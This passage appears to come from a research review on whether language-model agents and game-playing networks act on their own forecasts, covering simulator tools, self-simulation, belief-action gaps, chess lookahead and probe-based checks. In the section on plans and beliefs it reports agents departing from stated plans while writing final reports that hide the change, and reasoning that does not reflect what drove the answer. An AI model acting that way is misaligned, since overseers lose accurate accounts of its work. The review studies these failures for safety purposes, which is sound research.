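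| Critic's estimate, trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's estimate, true next observation | 70.4% |

In the second test, the agent made better choices when its world model predicted more accurately. The researchers trained one world model only on data from a warm-up phase and never updated it, so its predictions grew less accurate as the agent reached new situations. The agent's success rate with this model was 76.3% in ALFWorld and 38.7% in ScienceWorld, compared with 88.4% and 47.2% for a version that differed only in keeping the world model up to date. The results without updates come from a single run in each game.

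Accuracy also seems to matter when an agent practises inside a simulator. The Qwen team trained an agent on thousands of simulated office and computer tasks. The agent's score on one benchmark stayed at 48% when a general-purpose language model simulated the environment, but rose to 55% when *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s trained world model did. The agent acts on what the simulator shows it, so the simulator's mistakes mislead it directly.

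The content of a prediction matters most clearly when training uses it to compare actions or respond to them. RWML and Wang's auxiliary loss train the agent to produce a prediction but don't require its choice of action to depend on it.

To use the content, WM-PPO needed about three to four times as many GPU-hours as PPO. WM-PPO's critic also estimates only the chance of completing the task, so, like the value-equivalent models described earlier, it can miss a billing failure. A developer could train a second critic on safety violations, but that would require examples of violations, and someone would have to check for damage after each attempt.

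## Whether agents use the futures they write down

Training on predictions can improve an agent even if it has no forecast to consult when it acts. Other agents look ahead before choosing an action, either by querying a simulator or by writing down what they expect to happen. Looking ahead can fail to help because the agent doesn't request a forecast, misuses it, or learns nothing new from it.

### Agents with an accurate simulator

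In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models (language models that also take images) a simulator as a tool. The models acted as agents in four kinds of task, including navigating a room and pushing boxes onto target squares. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct. At each step, the agent could try an action in the simulator or take it in the environment itself. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model used the simulator at least once, and its success rates with and without the simulator available.

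| Model | Tasks with a simulation | Success, tool hidden | Success, tool offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

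Only the two GPT-5 models gained on average, and only by one or two points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and lost eight points, so getting an agent to use a simulator isn't enough to improve its performance. In a third condition, the researchers told the agents to simulate before every real action, and average success fell in all four tasks. They also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called it, and accuracy hardly changed for any model.

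Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the forecasts. Some agents kept simulating without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured, which could confirm a mistake but not reveal a better option. Agents tended to do worse on tasks where they called the simulator more, though the difficulty of those tasks may explain both the calls and the failures. The test may also have penalised simulation, because the published procedure counts simulated and real steps towards the same limit. The more an agent simulated, the fewer real moves it had left.

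All nine models are now old, but newer ones have had similar trouble. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Meet Language Models*, found that Gemini-3-Flash often didn't call a video world model even when encouraged to, and that forced calls didn't reliably improve its answers. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to decide when to call the world model and whether to trust the video. During training, an evaluator with access to the real outcome scored these decisions. Accuracy on puzzle questions rose to 72.3%, compared with 61.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples.

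The trained model called the world model on 42.5% of questions. Forcing a call on every question lowered its accuracy to 68.6%, and removing the step that checks the video lowered it to 65.3%. With that step in place, the model accepted 92% of the useful videos and 9% of the badly corrupted ones. Agents can evidently learn to use a simulator more sensibly, at least when the training data include real outcomes.

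Agents that work with text also do better when something filters out poor forecasts. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that remembers past transitions and shows the agent a forecast only if the world model gave its words a high enough probability. In one ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4-mini solved 49% of tasks within five attempts without a world model, 42% and 39% with two earlier world models, and 51% with the filtered one. But the filtered forecasts lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success in two of the four settings, and all the differences from having no world model were within the noise.

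More accurate forecasts made little difference to the agent's success. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly cleared the memory of an unfiltered version, the share of ScienceWorld observations it predicted exactly fell from 52% to 21%, but the agent's success fell by only about one point. The agent may have made little use of the forecasts. It could also correct mistakes after seeing what happened, and it kept its memory across the five attempts at each task.

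### Requiring simulation before acting

One recent study, *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), did get large gains from requiring simulation. Its agent manages a person's driving for a day, deciding when to leave, which way to go and where to park or refuel. The simulated city changes by the minute, with traffic jams, crashes and full car parks. The benchmark combines the day's time, lateness and money spent into one total, then compares it with the total for a reference plan made with full knowledge of the day. A completed day scores 100 if its total is no higher than the reference, and every extra 10% halves the score. A day scores 0 if the agent misses an errand or leaves too little fuel for the next day's commute.

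The method, SimAct, adds these steps:

1. The agent proposes up to four plans for the rest of the day.
2. A simulator runs each one to the end of the day in a copy of the city, using only forecasts and incidents the agent has already seen.
3. The simulator reports each plan's lateness, waiting, spending and remaining fuel, and recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day.
4. The agent follows the recommendation or overrides it.

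The agent has to do this at the start of the day and whenever events depart from the plan. It also can't give up while some simulated plan still completes the day.

Across 144 difficult days, SimAct raised the average score of eight current agents from 34.6 to 48.2, and every agent improved. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 38.3 to 62.5, and GPT-6 Sol from 50.7 to 59.7. Failures caused by too little fuel for the next day fell from 94 to 17. To avoid these failures, an agent has to notice a problem that will appear only after the current task is over, which is close to what a safety planner needs to do.

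The agents were newer than those in the earlier tool study, but the tool was also easier to use well because it compared whole plans instead of single actions and turned the results into a recommendation. The following table shows how two of the agents performed when Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 29.6 | 27.5 |
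| Agent predicts the outcomes itself | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| Simulator without a recommendation | 32.2 | 41.2 |
| Full method | 37.5 | 44.3 |

Both agents did worse with their own predictions than with the simulator's. Without a recommendation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained little because it ignored cheaper plans that it had just simulated. But when GPT-6 Sol had to follow every recommendation from the simulator, its score fell to 40.6, well below its score without simulation, because its own judgment of departure times was better than the forecast.

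The recommendation also gave the agents information about the scoring, because it ranked plans using the score's weights, which the agents' instructions didn't mention. Ranking plans without those weights still produced more than half of the average gain.

### Replacing only the forecast

In the driving study, the forecasts came from a separate program. WebDreamer, a web agent from 2025, uses self-simulation instead. The same language model predicts the page that would follow each candidate action and then rates the candidates by those predictions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that WebDreamer raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of web tasks from 26% to 37%. Earlier tests of such planners removed the simulation, but this also removed the text describing each candidate, so the tests couldn't show whether the prediction or the extra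 text had helped.

Chen and Chen kept a planner of this kind fixed and changed only the note it attaches to each candidate action. The model reads the note and rates the action from 1 to 9, and the agent carries out the action with the highest rating. The note was the model's own forecast, the true next observation or one of several placebos.

They tested this in ALFWorld, where a planning program can calculate the fewest steps needed to finish the game after each action. A choice counted as correct if no other candidate action would lead to a quicker finish. They graded 1,590 decisions, each with four candidates. One of the four was always impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. Choosing at random would be correct about 26% of the time.

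| Note on each candidate | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Purpose of the action | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Own forecast for a different candidate | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True observation with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
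| True observation for a different candidate | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| True observation with newly visible objects hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| True observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True observations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while the models' own forecasts changed it by at most 1.2 points. Wrong notes lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, so the models were using the notes. During training, however, mismatched observations often helped about as much as true ones. Practice at writing forecasts can help regardless of their content, but a planner that compares forecasts relies on that content to choose its actions.

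The full gain from true observations is too high a standard for a world model, because those observations revealed what was inside unopened cupboards, which no model could have predicted from the agent's history. When Chen and Chen hid the newly visible objects, the gain was 7.2 points for Llama and about 2.5 for the larger models. We could expect gains of roughly this size from a world model that perfectly predicted the effects of actions but nothing else.

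### Forecasts of impossible actions

The models' own forecasts failed to help mainly because they misjudged whether the agent could carry out an action at all. In one game, the Llama agent was standing at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. Without written forecasts, it correctly gave taking the CD the highest rating, 7.34. It then forecast that going to the garbage can, where it already was, would reveal the CD, although the game would have responded "Nothing happens." The forecast raised the rating of this useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, so the planner chose it.

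Llama's forecasts described 86% of the impossible actions as successful, compared with 25% for Qwen's and 27% for Gemma's. Better forecasts didn't help Qwen and Gemma much because, even without notes, they chose impossible actions in fewer than 4% of decisions. Their forecasts predicted the failure 80–84% of the time when the model had already rated the impossible action lowest, and so needed the forecast least, but 62% of the time otherwise. The larger models' forecasts therefore mostly repeated knowledge that already guided their choices, while Llama's lacked that knowledge.

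Other tests support this explanation. Correcting only each forecast's prediction of whether the action would work raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama and by just over 2 points for the others. Qwen's forecasts raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, but Llama's forecasts lowered the accuracy of both larger models. A forecast can help when it contains information that the model choosing the action doesn't have.

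Teaching an agent to write forecasts in the right format doesn't give it causal understanding. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) calls this a "format-capability gap", in which agents learn the structure of lookahead without reliably learning to predict. An agent about to rename a database column could write a well-organised forecast that ends with "migration complete" and become more confident in a harmful plan.

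### Why self-simulation still improved whole games

Self-simulation didn't help with single decisions, but it did help when the agents played 134 complete games.

| Method | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts without the planner | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Planner, no notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Planner, purpose of each action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Planner, recalled observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
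| Planner, own forecasts | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Planner, true next observations | 88.8% | 77.6% |

The single decisions mostly came from early in a game, when there was little to remember. Over a complete game the history gets longer, and a command such as "go to shelf 4" doesn't mention that the agent has already searched shelf 4. When the model forecasts a return visit, it tends to repeat what it saw there before. With these forecasts, return visits fell from 39% to 32% of Qwen's moves between places, and its average number of steps fell from 17.3 to 13.7.

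To test this explanation, Chen and Chen wrote notes that contained no predictions. Each note repeated what the agent had last seen at the destination, or stated that the agent hadn't been there. Qwen gained 9 points from its own forecasts and 6 from these notes.

The remaining gain may come from Qwen's general knowledge of where people keep things. Its forecasts predicted individual places poorly but were a reasonable guide to which kinds of place to try. When Qwen followed a forecast that placed the target somewhere new, the target was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without forecasts. In one game, the agent had to find a watch. Without forecasts, it searched the same twelve shelves twice and failed. With forecasts, it forecast watches on an armchair and a dresser, searched the furniture, found one in a drawer and finished the whole task in 16 steps, though it never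 went to the dresser, which did hold a watch.

The evidence is weaker for Gemma. Recalled observations recovered only 1.5 of its 6 points, a difference that could be chance. Its forecasts only brought it back to about the level it reached without the planner. Even for Qwen, recalled observations and forecasts differed by four games out of 134, in a single run.

Writing a forecast can save the model from searching a long history when it chooses an action, but it can't add facts that are missing from both the agent's history and the model's weights. Before a database migration, for example, writing a forecast might lead the agent to recall that it saw the old column name in a billing script an hour ago. If the agent never opened that script, it can only guess whether the script uses the column.

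### Plans and beliefs that don't reach the action

Doubts about written reasoning predate these agents. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation of its answer does not always reflect what produced the answer. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler to test whether the answers depended on it.

Agents also depart from their written plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps. When they did, their final reports were closer to the original plan than their actions had been, so a developer who compared only the plan and the report would miss some of the changes.

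A correlation between plans and actions can also be misleading, because changing the plan may not change the action. In the simulated auctions of *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), the wording of a plan predicted whether an individual bid was too high or too low. But when the researchers gave agents a risk-seeking persona, aggressive language became 60 points more common and the bids stayed the same.

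An agent can have the right belief and still take the wrong action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door. The model saw the whole map at every step. In three examples, it correctly answered that a wall blocked the way but still chose to walk into it. The researchers asked about the wall separately from the decision, so the model may not have considered the question when it chose its move.

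They measure such mismatches with the *belief–action gap*:

gap = max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

Here a is the chosen action, g is the value the agent seems to place on a state, and E is the average over the states the agent might believe it is in. The researchers estimated g from the agent's choices and the beliefs from its internal activations. If the best action has an expected value of 0.8 and the chosen one 0.3, the gap is 0.5.

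Reasoning before acting reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the agent's position became harder to read from its activations. This suggests that reasoning helped the agent act on what it knew, not just know more. However, the estimated values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and 45% after it. Some of the drop in the gap may therefore reflect a better estimate of g.

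The driving agents behaved similarly on a larger scale. In every run where a Claude model, GPT-5.6 Terra or GLM-5.3-Flash failed by leaving too little fuel for the next day, the agent had mentioned the next day's commute in its reasoning. When Hu and colleagues gave three agents a one-sentence reminder about the fuel reserve, these failures fell by 40–68%.

### Editing the reasoning and watching the action

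The most direct way to test whether text influences an action is to change the text. Okcu and colleagues took part of the reasoning from one maze decision and inserted it into another where the model had chosen a different direction. The model then assigned a probability of 60–67% to the direction that went with the inserted reasoning and 13–17% to its original direction. They also tried adding a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual action, and in 63% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice less than 10% of the time.

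Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked in *Computation, Not Memory* which part of the reasoning has this effect. In their task, an agent had to archive log files without moving any that were locked. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had switched, but not whether it was now on or off, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, 23% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

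The researchers then changed only the text before the command in 400 saved decisions. The table shows the share of attempts that broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock | 32% | 16% |
| Model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The models often moved files that the table listed as locked, even when the table was accurate and came immediately before the command. Besides having correct information about the state, the models needed to infer what it meant for the next command.

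A second experiment used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. Given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same changed the action in at most two pairs. Editing only the statements about the lock changed the action in just one pair. The action seems to follow the reasoning's conclusion and plan rather than each fact stated along the way. A developer who corrected "billing is unaffected" in an agent's reasoning might therefore not prevent the migration if the text still ended with a decision to run it.

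Written notes can also go out of date. In another test, Qwen3-8B had a correct note that a file was unlocked, then received a message that the lock had switched. Without new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its notes. With new reasoning, it still did so in 21 cases. Swapping the reasoning after a lock had switched redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

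An agent should respond to relevant changes without responding to irrelevant ones. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, combines these requirements in a score:

P(correct new action | the deciding fact changes) − P(action changes | only irrelevant details change)

Jia calls this property *causal state binding*. An agent that never changes its action scores 0, and one that reacts to everything loses points through the second term. In one test, removing the deciding fact lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. In another, two newer models chose correctly every time when they received only the deciding fact. The text giving that fact also contained the code for the correct action, which the models could copy, so this second result is less impressive.

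Jia's tests with mismatched facts are more informative about safety. When the deciding fact came from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53%. A simple program that checked whether the fact belonged to the current event, and deferred if it didn't, reduced both rates to about 3%. An agent could make the same mistake by following a forecast written for another database.

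### What would prove that a forecast guided an action

If an agent writes that renaming a column will break billing, and then adds a second column instead, the forecast may have changed the agent's mind, or the agent may have preferred the second column all along and written a forecast to match. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the maze agent's reasoning, made it choose, and found that its preferred action had typically settled about halfway through. A forecast written after that point could hardly have been the reason for the choice.

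A test could therefore start by making the agent choose an action before it writes the forecast. Researchers would then save the situation, replace the warning with a forecast that billing will keep working, and have the agent write the rest of its reasoning again, because an old conclusion could outweigh the edited forecast. If the agent now tends to rename the column immediately, and goes back to the safer plan when the warning is restored, the forecast influenced the action. Rewording the warning without changing its meaning should not change the agent's choice.

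An agent may treat an inserted forecast differently from one it wrote itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the agent write many forecasts from exactly the same text and comparing what it does after each. The forecasts then differ only through the randomness in how the model picks words, so no hidden factor can influence both the forecast and the action, just as when the actions in a log are randomised. If the agent delays the migration after most of the forecasts that mention billing but after few of the others, something in those forecasts affected its decision.

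The forecast might still have helped only by reminding the agent of something it had already seen. To test this, researchers could replace the forecast with a note that only repeats such information, like the line of billing code that contains the old name. If the note prevents the rename just as often, the agent didn't need the forecast.

None of these studies applied all of these tests to an agent that writes forecasts as part of its ordinary reasoning. Passing them would show that an agent's forecasts control its actions, but not that the forecasts are right. The Llama agent at the garbage can would pass the test of influence, because its forecast changed its choice from the correct action to a useless one.

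## Whether networks use the lookahead they compute internally

An agent that doesn't write out a forecast may still look ahead in its *activations*, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. Researchers can often read future moves or words from these numbers, but that doesn't show whether the network uses this information.

### Reading a forecast and testing its use

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simple example of the difference between predictable outputs and planning. A model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, yet an observer could probably predict many of its future outputs from its activations. A network can also carry information that no later step uses.

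Researchers can train *probes*, like those in the Othello and taxi studies, to predict a future move from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the move in an accessible form, provided the probe isn't computing the move itself. To check this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random weights.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in an important detail, copy the activations at one place from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. *Ablation* sets a component to zero, and *steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations. These tests can miss a cause, because disabling one component may not change the output if another carries the same information.

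The *logit lens* applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer. It shows roughly what the network would have output if the computation had stopped there.

### Future moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally searches through thousands of positions before it moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies its move-choosing network without the search. This network takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. It is a transformer that stores information separately for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine one square at a time.

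"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela's network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network has to choose only the knight move, but if it looks ahead, the information it stores on h4 should affect that choice.

In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

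One *attention head*, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a far larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 possible connections together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs of lookahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit. In puzzles with two promising lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz could also read the opponent's replies with probes, but found no significant direct role for them when patching. Cruz suggests the network may use this information indirectly.

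All of this evidence comes from difficult puzzles, most of which the network solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

A network can learn to plan without training on next-state prediction. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone, without a separate world model. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

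For each square, the researchers trained probes to read whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Other probes read whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, these routes became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to plan.

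Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the first step of the long route to the appropriate square. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90–99% of the time, compared with 28–34% for random directions of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% for random directions. The agent followed a specific plan the researchers gave it, even though its own plan was better. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses its lookahead than accurate probes alone, though it comes from a small, fully visible world.

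### Rhymes chosen in advance

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example in a language model, from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its activations at the end of the first line already contained a pattern for "rabbit". When Lindsey's team suppressed that pattern, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The pattern therefore influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

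That study relied on a few examples from one closed model, so Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they steered each model towards a new rhyme for the second. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. To test whether steering had also changed the earlier words of the second line, they removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had made it more likely.

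Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering changed the final rhyme in the larger models, but the new wording didn't make that rhyme easier to reach. Their test kept the first line and continued steering while the model completed the second, which may have hidden a small effect of the wording. They did find planning over a shorter distance. When the next noun was going to be "accountant", removing the 14-billion-parameter model's pattern for that word made it less likely to write "an" instead of "a".

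Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case of information that probes can read but the network doesn't seem to use. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions. They then patched in activations from a line that ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

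| Model | Activations patched at the rhyme word | Activations patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of these models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The others took it directly from the rhyme word, so changing the copy at the line break had almost no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, with 20 samples each, but the difference is too large for the small sample to matter much. A developer who had only the probe results could have edited the other models at the line break, with little effect.

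### Solutions that later layers override

A network can also use its lookahead and still give the wrong answer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They found what they call *forgotten puzzles*, in which the correct move was the top choice at some middle or late layer but not in the final output.

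Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficult puzzles, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to give each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore follow the winning line after someone else had started it. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68% of them, the network instead chose a quiet move.

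One possible explanation is luck. A weak middle layer that likes checks and captures will sometimes pick the right sacrifice without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect on the correct first move.
- Cutting the attention connection from the third move's square to the first's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 62% of puzzles, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.
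- Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

The effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, but the same mechanism was clearly operating. It is less certain how often the middle layers needed it to find the solution. In one group of puzzles, patching had shown that lookahead was present, and the correct move was still the top choice one layer before the end. Cutting the connection removed the correct move from the top in 30% of these puzzles, while cutting all the other connections in that head did so in 10%. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the 30% to 44%. The 30% and 44% figures are minimum estimates, since the information may also travel by other routes.

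The network has a second output, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The value head made these estimates for positions in which the move had already been made. For the original puzzle position, its average estimate of the chance of winning was only 22%, compared with 76% after the correct move, so the two outputs don't contradict each other about the same position. A simple planner that tried both moves and compared the value head's estimates would nearly always have picked the correct one.

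### Cautious chess as the cause

Sandmann and colleagues blame what they call "safety priors". "Safety" here means cautious chess, such as protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, not preventing harm to people.

To measure this caution, they used scores from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which rate features such as king safety. For each layer, they averaged how much the possible moves would change a score, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move:

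preference = Σ P(move) × (score after the move − score before it)

If a layer gives a 70% chance to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and a 30% chance to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while late layers moved towards defence.

The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. They worked out the steering direction from ordinary games and chose its strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the separate set, it solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Steering in random directions helped much less.

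This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but puzzles are a favourable test. Nearly all the forgotten puzzles begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive should help even if it doesn't restore a solution that the network had already found. Steering also solved 34% of the separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved, so some of the 71.7% may be new solutions.

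Another result supports the override idea more directly. When the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the improvement in the recovered forgotten puzzles appeared only in the final layer. The early change seems to have helped mainly by weakening what the final layer does.

### A fault in the network rather than its training target

Developers train Leela's network to imitate the results of a search, rather than training it on puzzle solutions. In the search, the engine explores many continuations and counts how often it tries each move. If the search also favoured the quiet moves, the network would be doing what it was trained to do.

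Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on every puzzle. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and made it the top choice in 99.4% of cases. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The network was probably never trained on them, and instead used a heuristic that works well in ordinary games.

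The researchers also compared the normal network with a version that chose its moves one layer early. The table shows, to the nearest percent, how often the engine played the correct first move with different amounts of search. When it searches only one position, the engine plays the network's top choice.

| Maximum positions searched | Forgotten, normal | Forgotten, one layer early | Solved, normal | Solved, one layer early |
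|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% | 100% | 77% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Without search, skipping the last layer would recover about 3,800 forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 solved ones, so the layer is useful overall. It does make mistakes with some sacrifices, but search corrects nearly all of them because it examines what happens after the sacrifice.

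### From one chess network to agents

The causal tests show that lookahead can affect the probabilities of moves without determining the answer, but they don't show how often this happens in other networks. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but ran the causal tests on only one. The 8,648 puzzles also don't give a failure rate for ordinary chess, because the researchers chose difficult positions with a single winning move.

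Sandmann and colleagues argue that the conditions that could lead a network to override its own lookahead are common. Networks trained to reduce an average loss learn habits that are right on average, but a habit can conflict with what the network computes in an unusual case. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies of language models in which later layers overrode a correct answer present in the middle layers. In one, the prompt included false examples, and in the other, the model tended to agree with the user. These studies make similar overrides in agents plausible, though they examined answers to questions, not the consequences of actions.

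Leela's training favoured caution, but an agent rewarded for completing tasks might have the opposite habit of pressing on. A language agent that reasons in writing has more chances to use an early conclusion than a chess network that answers in a single pass. But Sandmann and colleagues point out that training on sampled reasoning can correct a bad habit only if some of the samples don't follow it.

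Suppose developers train a probe to read from an agent's activations whether a database migration will break billing, and the probe is right 95% of the time. The agent might still run a migration when the probe predicts that it will break billing. The agent's choice may not depend on the forecast, just as most of the rhyming models did not use the copy at the line break. The forecast may also make the agent less likely to run the migration, but not enough to outweigh a stronger tendency to finish the task. Or the agent may have no preference against breaking billing, and use the forecast only to plan an apology to customers.

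Patching could rule out the first possibility. Developers would replace the activations that encode the forecast of failure with those from a case where billing keeps working, and check whether the agent becomes more likely to run the migration. But even a clear effect wouldn't show that the agent avoids the harm. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the lookahead connection reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, but the network didn't choose that move even with the connection intact. Developers would also have to count how often the agent goes ahead when its activations contain a correct forecast of harm.

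They could also have a separate program stop the agent whenever the probe predicts a billing failure. This doesn't require the agent to act on its own forecast, but the probe must stay accurate on the live system.

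## What good performance proves about an agent's model

The chess network and the box-pushing agent both learned to look ahead without being trained on next-state prediction. Perhaps any agent that acts well enough must have learned what its actions cause, whatever its training objective. If so, developers could infer from good performance alone that an agent has a causal model.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. In his view, agents can behave intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without an internal representation of the world (summarised in Richens, Abel and colleagues, *General agents contain world models*, 2025). Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem (1970) shows very little, although people often take it to mean that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, which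 would contradict Brooks. A policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a "model" in their sense. Two recent theorems require more of the agent and prove more about what it has learned.

### Coping with changes to the environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and the agent may see only some of them. A *utility* function scores the outcome. The decision affects the score but none of the other variables the score depends on. For example, an agent might predict each evening whether the billing job will fail that night, and get one point if it is right and none if it is wrong.

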